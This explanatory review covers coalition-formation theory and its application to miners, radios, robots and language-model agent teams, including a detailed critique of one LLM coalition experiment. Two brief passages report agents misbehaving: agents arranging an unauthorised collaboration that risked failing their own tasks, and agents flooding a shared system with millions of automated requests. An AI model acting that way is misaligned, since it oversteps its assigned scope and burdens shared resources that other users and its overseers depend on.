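Ye and colleagues simulated networks of around 20 miners and averaged the results over 500 runs. They compared three arrangements, in which every miner works alone, joins at most one coalition, or joins up to three. The percentages below are increases in total profit, which includes both the miners' and the provider's profit.

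| What the test varied | One coalition each, compared with working alone | Up to three each, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of miners | 10.42–12.48% | 12.64–17.63% |
| Transactions per block | 35.41–86.67% | 17.39–27.92% |
| Fixed reward per block | 18.63–23.48% | 14.22–33.31% |

These gains are large, but they don't measure how much the miners benefit, because the provider's profit makes up most of the total over much of the tested range. In the three-miner example, overlap raises the provider's income by 25 per cent, from 60 to 75, but the miners' combined profit by only 7 per cent, from 70 to 75.

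The model also favours overlap because it leaves out any overhead from coordinating with more partners. Ye and colleagues did not calculate the best possible total, so we don't know how much more the miners and the provider could gain.

Some of the simulation's settings, such as the average of ten minutes per block, come from real blockchains. Others are far from realistic. For example, the chosen difficulty gives each attempt a 71 per cent chance of passing the test, whereas Bitcoin miners need an enormous number of attempts. Real miners work in pools, and Ye and colleagues note that they can often join more than one, but the gains in the table come entirely from the simulation.

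### Small cells that share radio channels

Some networks have rules that guarantee agents eventually stop changing coalitions. *Coalitional Games with Overlapping Coalitions for Interference Management in Small Cell Networks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2014) studies small base stations that improve coverage in places such as offices. Neighbouring stations interfere with each other if they transmit on the same channel at the same time. Stations in a coalition pool some of their channels and take turns using them, and a station that contributes more channels gets more time.

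Each station in the simulations has four channels and can put them into different coalitions. It can move a channel from one coalition to another only if the move meets three conditions:

- The station's own data rate rises.
- The total data rate of the whole network rises.
- The combined data rate of the stations in the coalition it joins does not fall.

A station can also withdraw a channel to use it independently, in which case only the first two conditions apply. Both kinds of move raise the network's total, so no earlier structure can return and the stations must eventually stop.

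The second condition guarantees this, but it is the hardest to apply. Zhang and colleagues intend the stations to decide without a central controller, but a station would need to know how its move affects interference throughout the network, including for stations it never negotiates with. A selfish station would also have to turn down moves that benefit it at the network's expense, so the final arrangement is stable only as long as the stations follow the rules.

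In simulations with ten stations, overlapping coalitions achieved a total data rate 32 per cent higher than no cooperation and 9 per cent higher than disjoint coalitions. *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games for Emerging Communication Networks* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2015) reports a gain of 20 to 40 per cent over disjoint coalitions in a different simulation of small cells. The gain was small when the stations were far apart, because they seldom interfered with each other. It disappeared when they were extremely close, because interference between coalitions then outweighed all other effects.

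Wang and colleagues also simulated radios that try to detect whether a licensed user is transmitting, so that they can use the frequency when it is free. Each radio divides its limited bandwidth among the radios it reports to. The probability of a wrong decision was a quarter as high with overlapping coalitions as with disjoint ones.

### When a departure hurts nobody

*Collaborative Smartphone Sensing using Overlapping Coalition Formation Games* (Di, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which a platform pays phone users to collect data, for example to map noise in a city. The users divide their upload capacity among tasks. A task's payment grows in proportion to the data it receives, up to a maximum, and its participants share the payment according to their contributions. Users can settle on a division of capacity without anyone calculating the network's total payoff.

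Users can join a task, leave one or move from one to another. As with the miners, a newcomer must not lower the pay of those already working on a task, but a user can leave without permission.

The difference is that leaving never hurts the users who stay. Suppose a task pays 6 per unit of data, up to a maximum of 60, and two users contribute 5 and 4 units. They receive 30 and 24. If one leaves, the other's pay does not change. If a task has more data than it needs and a user leaves, fewer users share the payment, so those who remain gain. Each transfer or new membership therefore raises the mover's profit without reducing anyone else's. The users' total profit keeps rising until nobody can make another such move.

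This argument would fail for a task with a threshold, where one departure can leave the other participants with nothing. The consent rule can also block a change that would increase a task's payment. A third user could add 3 units to the task above and raise its payment from 54 to 60, but the first two users would refuse because their shares would fall to 25 and 20.

In simulations with 20 tasks, 20 users stopped within 80 rounds and 50 users within 240. The platform did better than when it paid each user individually for data. However, users could also work on several tasks under individual payment, so this comparison measures the effect of the payment rule, not the benefit of overlap. Di and colleagues did not test disjoint coalitions.

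Other models protect the remaining members directly. In *Federated Digital Twin Construction via Distributed Sensing* (2025), a sensor can quit a coalition only if it gains nothing from staying and its departure does not lower any other member's utility. However, this rule could trap a sensor in a coalition that leaves it worse off.

### A more general argument

Wang and colleagues use the optimistic rule from the theory of core stability to explain more generally why moves stop. If the agents that deviate gain and the partners that stay keep their old payoffs, the total payoff must rise, so the agents can never return to an earlier structure.

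For this to work, the deviators must compensate their partners for any losses, as in Wang and colleagues' formula. Under the standard optimistic rule, deviators can abandon a project even if it then collapses. In the earlier construction example, company 2 gained 2 by leaving outcome C, but the hospital project could then pay nothing, and total earnings fell from 30 to 20.

Wang and colleagues also describe a search for profitable deviations that takes polynomial time in the number of agents if only small groups deviate and each agent joins only a few coalitions. Even then, if pairs of agents can deviate and each agent has up to 10 units and can join up to three coalitions, the search may need about 26 billion evaluations per pair.

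### Robots take turns instead

A radio can serve two coalitions at the same time by dividing its channels between them, but a robot can't be in two places at once. Drones have both a radio and a body, so researchers model them with either overlapping or disjoint coalitions. Ye and colleagues cite an overlapping game by Qi and colleagues for allocating resources in networks of different kinds of drone. *A Coalition Formation Approach to Coordinated Task Allocation in Heterogeneous UAV Networks* (2017) uses disjoint teams. A drone that detects a target but lacks the resources to deal with it calls for others and leads the team that forms.

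Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn (2020), in *Anytime and Efficient Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints*, explain why physical teams are usually disjoint. Their agents are ambulances and fire brigades in a city after an earthquake. Each task has a location, an amount of work and a deadline, and an agent must finish one task and travel to the next before starting it. Two teams working in different places at the same time therefore have no members in common.

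An agent can still help with many tasks, with different partners each time, but it has to do them in sequence. Dividing its time between tasks therefore uses up more working time than it does for a server. A fire brigade that splits a two-hour shift between two fires half an hour apart has only an hour and a half to fight them. The order of the tasks also matters, since a brigade that goes to the wrong fire first may miss the deadline for the other.

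The aim is to complete as many tasks as possible. An older algorithm looks one step ahead and prefers tasks that leave time to complete many others, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In computational tests, Capezzuto and colleagues' algorithm completed up to 30 per cent more tasks and was up to 10,000 times faster.

Robots can also split their time among several tasks by putting those tasks into one coalition. *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2010) models drones or mobile base stations that collect data from devices too weak to transmit it over long distances. Each coalition contains agents and the devices they serve. The agents visit these devices in a repeating cycle, so the devices share the agents even though the coalitions are disjoint. In a larger coalition, each device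 waits longer between visits. In simulations with 5 agents and up to 25 devices, the average payoff was at least 30 per cent higher than when the agents divided nearby devices equally.

*Scalable Coalition Formation for Extremely Large Collectives* (Pusalkar, 2026) describes methods for assigning up to 10,000 robots to tasks in disjoint teams. The methods build on GRAPE-S, which treats the assignment as a hedonic game. Each robot chooses a team based on the team's size and keeps track of every other robot's assignment, which requires a large number of messages.

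A newer version, LN-GRAPE-S, takes advantage of mass-produced robots coming in only a few types. One leader for each type assigns all the robots of that type, and only the leaders negotiate. In tests with 10,000 robots and 5,000 tasks, maximum communication fell from 9,763 megabytes to 6.55 megabytes. LN-GRAPE-S found the best assignment in 96 per cent of all trials. Like Cohen's game with consultants, it has a potential function, which guarantees that the leaders reach a Nash stable arrangement.

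Every robot in these tests had two capabilities but contributed both to the same team. Pusalkar has yet to test the method in realistic conditions, where robots fail and new tasks arrive during a mission. The plan is for leaders to move robots between teams when this happens, starting with those whose departure would cause the least disruption. Leaders would consider how important a robot's current task is, whether it can be interrupted and how far away the new task is.

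## An experiment with language-model agents that choose their own teams

The radios and robots in these simulations follow decision rules that engineers wrote. An agent controlled by a large language model instead reads a description of its options and answers in words, so researchers have to ask it what it prefers. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether such agents settle into stable teams. The teams are disjoint and the agents cannot pay one another, so the paper models team formation as a hedonic game.

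### The agents, the payoffs and the prompt

The experiment had six agents, two running on each of three models from 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Guo and colleagues scored every agent from 0 to 1 on mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, using 100 test questions for each skill.

| Agent | Model | Mathematics | Facts | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.723 |
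| 2 | GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.713 |
| 3 | Claude 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.713 |
| 4 | Claude 3 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 5 | Llama 3 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.673 |
| 6 | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.663 |

A coalition *S* with *k* members has the value

*v*(*S*) = *q*(*S*) − 0.15 × *k*^1.3.

The function *q*(*S*) averages the highest score any member has in each of the three skills. The second term is a coordination penalty that grows faster than the team does. Each member's payoff is an equal share, *v*(*S*)/*k*.

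In each episode, the agents receive one question and start out divided into teams. Every round, they compare their own team with the alternatives, and one agent may move. The episode ends when no agent would choose to move, or after 30 rounds.

Guo and colleagues designed a five-step prompt called Coalition-of-Thought. The agent lists what each team's members can do, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each team would perform, considers the coordination overhead, and states a preference. They compared this prompt with five other methods, running 400 episodes with each of the six.

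| Method | Nash-stable episodes | Consistency | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Greedy choice of the highest payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Several chains of reasoning and a vote | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Five-step prompt | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Consistency is the probability that an agent gives the same preference when asked about the same two teams again.

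### By the formula, every team loses

An agent working alone has a coordination cost of 0.15, so agent 1 earns 0.723 − 0.15 = 0.573 alone, and agent 6, the weakest, earns 0.513. The best pair is agents 1 and 4, whose highest scores are 0.68, 0.81 and 0.76, an average of 0.75. A pair's coordination cost is 0.15 × 2^1.3 = 0.369, which leaves 0.381, or 0.19 for each agent.

| Team size | Coordination cost | Best payoff per member among the six agents | Payoff per member if the team had perfect scores |
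|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.91 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.22 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1.54 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Six agents can form 203 structures of disjoint teams. Only the one in which everyone works alone is Nash-stable, because any agent in a team would gain by leaving it and no agent working alone would gain by joining another.

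Changing the coordination cost would not make any pair better for its members than working alone. If coordination were free, every agent would earn at least 0.66 alone and at most 0.375 in a pair. Giving each member the team's full value instead of a share would not help either, because the best pair is worth only 0.381, while the weakest agent earns 0.513 alone.

Under this formula, a team's value is always less than its members' combined value when they work separately, whatever their scores are. At least one member would therefore be better off alone, even if members could pay each other. This is because the highest score in a skill is never more than the sum of the members' scores, so *q*(*S*) is at most the sum of their individual averages, while the coordination cost of a team of *k* is more than *k* times the cost of working alone.

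The paper's worked example has the same problem. It uses three agents with more specialised skills and shows that agents earn 0.10 each in a pair and 0.02 each in a group of three. It leaves out what each agent would earn alone, which is between 0.30 and 0.34.

Working alone isn't always stable under the formula. An appendix describes a single-skill game in which a weak agent earns 0.25 alone and 0.32 with a strong partner, which earns 0.85 alone. The weak agent joins the strong one, which then leaves to work alone, so no structure is stable. The six agents in the experiment are too similar for this to happen.

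Real teams do not always match the formula's assumption that a team is as good as its best member at each skill. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams of language models performed up to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member, even when they knew which member that was. By contrast, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, let fixed teams of three models learn how to organise their discussions. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, one such team answered 66.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 48.8 per cent for its strongest member. Counting a question as correct whenever at least one member had solved it independently would have given only 59.0 per cent. But even a gain of this size could not make teamwork worthwhile in Guo and colleagues' game, where two agents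 with a perfect joint score get 0.32 each.

### What the stability rates measure

The reported rates are possible because Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking the agents, not by applying the formula. At the end of each episode, they asked each agent whether it would prefer any other team, repeated each question three times and took the majority answer. They counted the episode as stable if every majority answer was no.

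The full prompt in the paper's appendix gives the agents their scores and each team's, but not the cost formula or the rule for dividing value. A shorter version in the main text includes the phrase "per-capita expected value" but not how to calculate it. An agent could therefore reasonably aim to choose the team most likely to answer the question correctly rather than to maximise its payoff.

These aims can differ widely, as one episode that the paper presents as a success shows. Agent 1 was working alone and joined agents 2 and 3 because its mathematics would complement their factual knowledge. It estimated that the team's coverage of the necessary skills would rise from 0.72 to 0.83, although none of the three has a score above 0.78. The teams then reached a structure that the agents called stable. By the formula, agent 1's payoff had fallen from 0.57 to 0.04, and its new partners' payoffs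 from 0.18 to 0.04.

The overall results also conflict with the formula. If every structure were equally likely, random assignment would produce the stable one in about 0.5 per cent of episodes, but the reported rate is 28.3 per cent. Greedy agents that followed the formula would all be working alone after at most five moves, so they should reach stability in every episode, but they are reported to do so in 52.1 per cent.

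With the five-step prompt, the agents formed 2.8 teams on average. There are six teams when everyone works alone and at least one otherwise, so everyone worked alone in at most 36 per cent of episodes. At least half of the episodes counted as stable must therefore have ended in a structure that is unstable by the formula.

The percentages are still a useful measure of whether agents say they are content with their teams. They suggest that the five-step prompt makes agents more likely to settle on an arrangement and stick to it. They do not measure how often agents find an arrangement that no agent has a reason to leave.

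The tests of individual steps fit this reading. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps lowered the stability rate by 7.8 percentage points, the most of any step, while removing the step about coordination costs lowered it by only 2.4. The prompt encourages agents to look for partners who complement them, but the formula's penalty for teamwork is much larger than any gain from such partners.

The number of agents behind these results is also unclear. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports the same rates of 73.2, 58.4 and 41.8 per cent, but describes the first as an aggregate over groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. The paper gives 73.2 per cent for six agents, 82.3 for four and 64.8 for eight. A simple average over the thesis's three group sizes could equal 73.2 only if groups of 16 were more stable than groups of eight, but the paper reports that stability falls as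 groups grow.

### Are consistent answers more important than good ones?

Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on whether agents choose consistently than on whether they choose the best team. An agent that always prefers the same mediocre team will stay in it, but one whose preferences change can restart the process. In one unstable episode, agent 2 kept joining and leaving the same team because its answers kept changing.

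But even perfectly consistent agents can keep changing partners forever, as they would in the earlier hedonic game where three agents' preferences form a cycle.

The mathematical argument for the claim is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a stable structure. It multiplies the probability that the agents make all their decisions consistently by the probability, called *γ*, that consistent agents reach a stable structure. Guo and colleagues count five difficult decisions, with a consistency of 0.86, and ten easy ones, with a consistency of 0.98. They set *γ* to 0.90, which gives

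0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.47 × 0.82 × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The observed rate of 73.2 per cent is well above this bound, but the bound uses a *γ* of 0.90 taken from the same experiment, where 90 per cent of the episodes with consistent decisions ended in stability. The theorem guarantees only a *γ* of 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 15 per cent.

Even 0.38 is too high, because it depends on a minimum gap of 0.08 between any two different payoffs an agent can receive. Guo and colleagues say they verified this gap for all teams of up to four, but agent 1 would receive 0.182 with agent 2 and 0.185 with agent 3. With that gap of about 0.003, the bound falls below 1 per cent.

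The proof also assumes that whenever an agent gains by moving, the combined value of all the teams rises. Guo and colleagues report that they checked this for every move in their game, but the assumption fails when agents 5 and 6 are a pair and agent 1 is alone. If agent 5 leaves agent 6 to join agent 1, its payoff rises from 0.157 to 0.182, but the combined value of the teams involved falls from 0.887 to 0.877.

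The experimental evidence cannot separate consistency from good judgement. Across the methods, consistency correlates above 0.99 with how well the agents' preferences match the formula's ranking of teams. The measurement also favours consistency. Its final check asks agents to repeat preferences they have already expressed, so an agent with firm but bad preferences passes.

Some of the paper's other results count against the claim. When Guo and colleagues made the models' answers more random, the consistency of agents using the five-step prompt fell to 0.64, the same as with the direct question. These agents still reached stability in 54.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 41.8 per cent for the direct question, so something besides consistency must have helped.

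Mixed groups were less consistent than groups made up only of GPT-4 agents (0.86 versus 0.91) but more accurate (0.81 versus 0.76).

### Must an agent belong to only one team?

Guo and colleagues justify disjoint teams by arguing that limited resources prevent an agent from contributing to several coalitions during the same task. Model providers cap how many requests a customer can send each minute, computing budgets are finite, and a model's context window can hold only so much text.

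In an overlapping coalition formation game, agents divide their limited resources among coalitions. An agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that providers count and charge for, could use 60,000 on one project and 40,000 on another. If every project needed 60,000, the agent could join only one. Whether teams share members would then depend on the sizes of the tasks and budgets, so a researcher would not need to rule out shared members beforehand.

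Software can already divide some of these resources. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that used one provider account at the same time. Three of them failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens, although the account had enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn. Agyemang and colleagues built a program that queues the agents' requests, retries failed ones and gives each agent a share of a common token budget. In most simulated tests with ten or more agents, nearly all agents failed without the program, and at most 18 per cent failed with it. The program divides resources among agents, but an agent could use the same method to give each of its teams a fixed share. In *DEALS* (2026), a system for distributing tasks among language-model agents, each agent can process several tasks at once, up to a set limit.

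The context window is a better reason for exclusive teams. Agyemang and colleagues list it as a resource that "cannot be shared or paged", meaning an agent can't move part of it into storage and bring it back later. An agent with two projects must fit both into one window or keep switching between them. If it must reread 80,000 tokens at each switch, ten switches use 800,000, more than the 50,000 to 500,000 that Agyemang and colleagues give for a whole coding session.

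Unlike a person, a software agent can be copied, so its owner can put one copy in each of two teams instead of dividing one agent between them. The teams are then disjoint if each copy counts as an agent, but they overlap if the owner counts as the agent, because both copies draw on the same budget. The copies still need to coordinate if one learns something that the other needs.

Agents may be bad at dividing resources among themselves. In one test in *Worse Together* (2026), agents working for different users shared a limited budget for running computing jobs. Agents based on Anthropic's Opus 5 model achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they negotiated as equals, and 64 per cent when a single agent received all the users' requests. As groups grew, a smaller share of the agents did anything. These results favour simple membership rules or a central planner, although the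 same difficulty arises whenever separate teams share one account.

Guo and colleagues' formula cannot settle the question because it does not account for resources. It gives a team the full benefit of a member's scores and does not specify what happens if that member spends half its tokens elsewhere. If agents could join extra teams without loss, as in Cohen's model, agent 1 could earn 0.57 alone and another 0.19 with agent 4. Both agents would gain from the extra team, so the structure in which every agent works only alone would no longer be stable. A fair test of the one-team rule would have to measure how much an agent's performance drops when it divides its tokens or context window.

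### Later experiments with teams that share agents

The closest later experiment is *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026). The system keeps a library of teams, and the same agent can be a candidate for several of them. For each task, a language model selects a suitable team or creates a new one, and another model recruits agents from that team's candidates. When agents change teams, they keep the skills they have learned, but the rules about who passes what to whom stay with the team.

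Cao and colleagues compared EvoTeam with Meta-Team, an earlier system that adapts a single shared team. When each system learned from one benchmark at a time, EvoTeam averaged 58.9 and Meta-Team 58.3. When they learned from a mixture of benchmarks, EvoTeam averaged 59.6 and Meta-Team 55.6. Keeping several teams therefore seems to help mainly when tasks vary.

But this overlap differs from the overlap in the 2010 model. The system uses one team for each task, so an agent never has to divide its effort between two teams on the same task. The agents also don't choose their teams, so the experiment cannot test whether any agent would leave its team if it could.

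In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026), a planner likewise selects one team for each task. It keeps adding the most useful agent until the next one would cost more than it contributes. In a simulation with eight candidates, this rule chose about two agents on average and achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 38.8 per cent when every agent took part. The rule's score fell to as low as 66 per cent when the planner's estimates were noisy or some agents were valuable only in combination.

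Eslami's simulation used no language models, and Eslami calls Guo and colleagues' 2,400 episodes a much higher standard of evidence. Applied to Guo and colleagues' formula, Eslami's rule would choose agent 1 and then stop, because adding agent 4 would raise the team's average score by 0.027 but the coordination cost by 0.219.

### Do language-model agents act in their own interest?

Theories of stability assume that agents leave when they can do better elsewhere. A language model may stay because it has learned to be agreeable. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) faced this problem in *Digital Pantheon*, when they simulated the negotiations that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They argue that training models to be helpful and neutral prevents them from holding partisan positions for long.

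Each party had its own version of Google's Gemma 3 model, trained to make the agents more partisan. Each version first learned to answer questions in its party's voice, then learned from pairs of answers to prefer the party's position over a neutral or opposing one. During the negotiations, the agents could also look up passages in their party's manifesto. A chair drafted an agreement on each of 22 topics and revised it over four rounds.

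In all three runs, the largest party, N-VA, had the most influence on the final text. Of the influence that Van Mulders and colleagues could trace to a party, N-VA had about 40 per cent and the two smaller parties had 32 and 28 per cent. The chair used the same trained model as N-VA, which may have helped that party. In the simulated agreements, 46 per cent of the measures fully or partly matched the real agreement.

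Van Mulders and colleagues offer limited evidence that ordinary models could not have played these roles, and rely mainly on earlier research. In their own first tests, a chair without partisan training favoured moderate parties, even after being told each party's voting power. They leave a full comparison between trained and untrained party agents to future work.

The simulation also leaves out the decision that matters most for stability, which is whether to leave the coalition. Van Mulders and colleagues chose the three coalition parties in advance, and the agents could not leave. In reality, the parties held 70 of the 124 seats, and any one of them could have ended the coalition's majority by leaving. An agent that defends its manifesto would not necessarily threaten to leave to get a better deal.

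Other studies also give reasons to doubt that agents are simply self-interested. Pappu and colleagues found in their study of experts that teams sought consensus instead of deferring to the member who knew most. In their paper on self-organising teams, they describe an unauthorised collaboration in July 2026 in which some agents looked for others willing to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.

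Researchers can measure how selfish a model is instead of assuming it. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests 41 models in six economic games. It compares their choices with those of purely self-interested players and with outcomes where nobody could gain without someone else losing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 500 varied scenarios per game to separate a model's preferences from its mistakes. Guo and colleagues' experiment needed a similar distinction, since an agent that joins a team with a lower payoff may value teamwork, misjudge the payoff or not know how it is calculated.

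An agent's preferences can also change with its instructions. Guo's thesis gives the example of an assistant that interprets financial rules for a bank, its regulators and its auditors. The bank wants lenient interpretations and the regulators want strict ones, so a model may rank the same two options differently depending on whose prompt it receives. A coalition that is stable under one prompt may therefore be unstable under another, even if the model, its skills and the available tasks stay the same.

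## How deployed systems of AI agents divide work

Guo and colleagues let their agents choose their own teams, but in most systems now in use, an orchestrator splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents. These agents usually work for the same customer. Agents that belong to different organisations need a common protocol to find and hire one another. If several of them offer the same service, they form a market.

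### Orchestrators and subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a research question into separate lines of inquiry and starts a subagent for each. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own context window, and report to the lead agent, which combines their findings. On Anthropic's own research tests, this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. Performance depended mainly on how many tokens the agents used.

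The lead agent alone decides who is in the team. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) explains that a subagent does one task and stops running once it has returned the result, so it cannot divide its time between two teams. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a main agent can run up to six subagents at once unless the developer changes the limit. By default, subagents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, cannot start their own subagents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. At ChatGPT's "Ultra" setting, the model may start subagents without being asked, but at other settings OpenAI advises users to ask for them explicitly.

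Tokens are the main scarce resource. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the background information and also uses tokens for messages and summaries. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The customer pays for all these tokens, and the agents receive no payment.

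### Teams that stay together

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, an experimental feature of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The user's main session, called the lead, starts the teammates and writes a shared list of tasks. The lead can assign a task to a teammate, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next free one. The software prevents two teammates from claiming the same task and blocks each task until the tasks it depends on are complete.

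A teammate that claims its own work takes the next free task, even if another teammate would do it better. This is simpler than Shehory and Kraus's procedure, in which agents compare the values of possible coalitions before they commit to one.

The software also prevents teams from overlapping. Each session has exactly one team, which it cannot share with another session, and teammates cannot start their own teams. Anthropic recommends three to five teammates for most jobs, with five or six tasks each, because token costs rise in proportion to the number of teammates. Larger teams can also work, as when sixteen Claude agents built a 100,000-line C compiler, which Rijo reports in *Agent team* (2026).

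One arrangement in Anthropic's article on coordination lets an agent serve several groups. Agents subscribe to topics, and a router sends each message to the agents subscribed to its topic. In a computer security example, one agent investigates network alerts, another investigates stolen passwords, and both can ask a third agent for background information. The third agent in effect belongs to two coalitions, but unlike in an overlapping coalition formation game, nobody decides how much of its capacity each investigation gets.

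### What happens when agents organise themselves

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of 10 to 80 agents with less supervision. Each group had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Some groups were told only to form teams and work together, some received a list of team roles, and others took assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. The three versions produced similar results, and all the games were bad.

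In the same experiment, Anthropic measured how much the agents' work overlapped by calculating what share of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and most never became part of the finished program. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each stayed in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared many files and still got most of their changes accepted.

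No rule required the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents to work separately. Sharing files takes extra work to coordinate, which overlapping coalition games leave out, and avoiding that work may be sensible even when an agent has resources to spare.

Coordination is easier when agents do not depend on each other's work. In another experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. About half of the group's flaws were in code that the independent agents were not told to search, and Anthropic considers the tokens used per flaw comparable in the code that both searched. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look.

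### Hiring agents from other organisations

An orchestrator that needs an agent from another company can use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 fixed the protocol's rules on 12 March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

An agent that offers its services publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists its skills and how to contact it. A client, which may itself be an agent, reads the card and sends a message. The remote agent can answer at once or create a task, which it tracks until the work ends. According to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, the two can first negotiate what the task will include. The remote agent can also reject the task. Both sides therefore choose whether to work together, as in most theories of coalition formation.

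A remote agent can work for many clients at once, because each task has its own identifier. It can also do several tasks for the same client in parallel, such as booking a hotel and a snowmobile trip after it has booked the flight.

Clients cannot see this overlap. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires agents to show each client only the tasks it has permission to see, and forbids them to reveal that other tasks exist. This protects privacy, but a client cannot tell how much of an agent's capacity other clients are using. In the 2010 model, by contrast, the outcome specifies how much each agent contributes to every coalition.

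A2A also leaves out much of what an agent would need to choose the best partner. Ghumare notes that it has no standard registry of agents and no common definition of skills, so a client has to judge from names, tags and examples whether an agent suits the task. Separate protocols handle payment. The project's testing tools check whether an agent follows the protocol, but don't measure whether clients choose good agents.

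### Agents in a market

Researchers at Microsoft studied that choice in 2025 with a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace. Assistant agents looked for services on behalf of consumers, and service agents represented competing businesses. The assistants decided which business to hire, and that business received the payment.

The leading models' choices gave consumers close to the greatest possible benefit, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as useful to a business as a better offer. An agent that accepts the first offer may never compare the coalitions it could join, although theories of stability assume that it does.

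### Three agents, two clients

Suppose agents A, B and C have daily budgets of 70,000, 70,000 and 40,000 tokens. They are persistent, meaning they keep running and remember earlier work. Client X offers jobs that each need 100,000 tokens and pay $10, and client Y offers jobs that each need 80,000 tokens and pay $6. Both clients have plenty of jobs.

If one company owns all three agents, its orchestrator can add up their budgets and solve a knapsack problem. The total of 180,000 tokens is exactly enough for one job from each client, which pays $16. Two jobs for client Y would pay only $12. The orchestrator could assign the tokens like this:

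| Agent | Tokens for client X | Tokens for client Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 | – |
| B | – | 70,000 |
| C | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 80,000 |

No agent can finish a job alone, so if the teams had no members in common, the agents could complete only one job and earn at most $10. With overlapping teams, the company receives the full $16. It does not have to divide this money among the agents or give them a reason to stay.

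Now suppose the agents belong to three different companies, so this is a threshold task game. The best plan is the same, but the companies have to share the $16. Any two agents have at least 110,000 tokens between them, enough for one of client X's jobs, so each pair must receive at least $10. That leaves at most $6 for the third agent.

Splitting the payment for each job in proportion to tokens would break this condition. A would receive $7 and C $3 for client X's job, while B would receive $5.25 and C $0.75 for client Y's. B and C would receive $9 in total, but they could earn $10 by leaving and doing a job for client X together.

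The companies can prevent this by giving A $5.50 and C $4.50 from client X's job, and B $5.50 and C $0.50 from client Y's. This division is in the conservative core. C receives $5 in total, almost as much as A or B, although it contributes far fewer tokens. Its small budget is still enough to complete client X's job with either of them.

Both versions assume that a job needs the same number of tokens whether one agent does it or two agents share it. If sharing increased that number by even 1 per cent, the agents could no longer complete both jobs. If sharing tripled it, which is the low end of Anthropic's range, they could not complete any job.

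### Where the theory's assumptions hold

Tokens are easy to count and divide, so they fit the theory's idea of a resource better than most things agents use. Files do not fit it well, because two Claude Code teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. Anthropic therefore advises users to give each teammate different files. Some other resources can be divided only if someone enforces the shares. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They automated their requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million of them and accepted 117 jobs.

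The theory also assumes that agents know what each coalition would earn. Developers of deployed systems often do not know whether a team of agents is worth having. Anthropic has seen companies spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that a single agent with better instructions did just as well. An orchestrator could learn from past results, as Mamakos and Chalkiadakis's agents do, but it would need results from comparable tasks.

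Another assumption is that agents receive the payments and care about them. In deployed systems, the payments go to companies, so the companies are the players. Within a company, the problem is usually to find the most valuable plan, which is also the problem Shehory and Kraus addressed. Stability matters mainly between companies, because each company can compare its share with what it could earn elsewhere.

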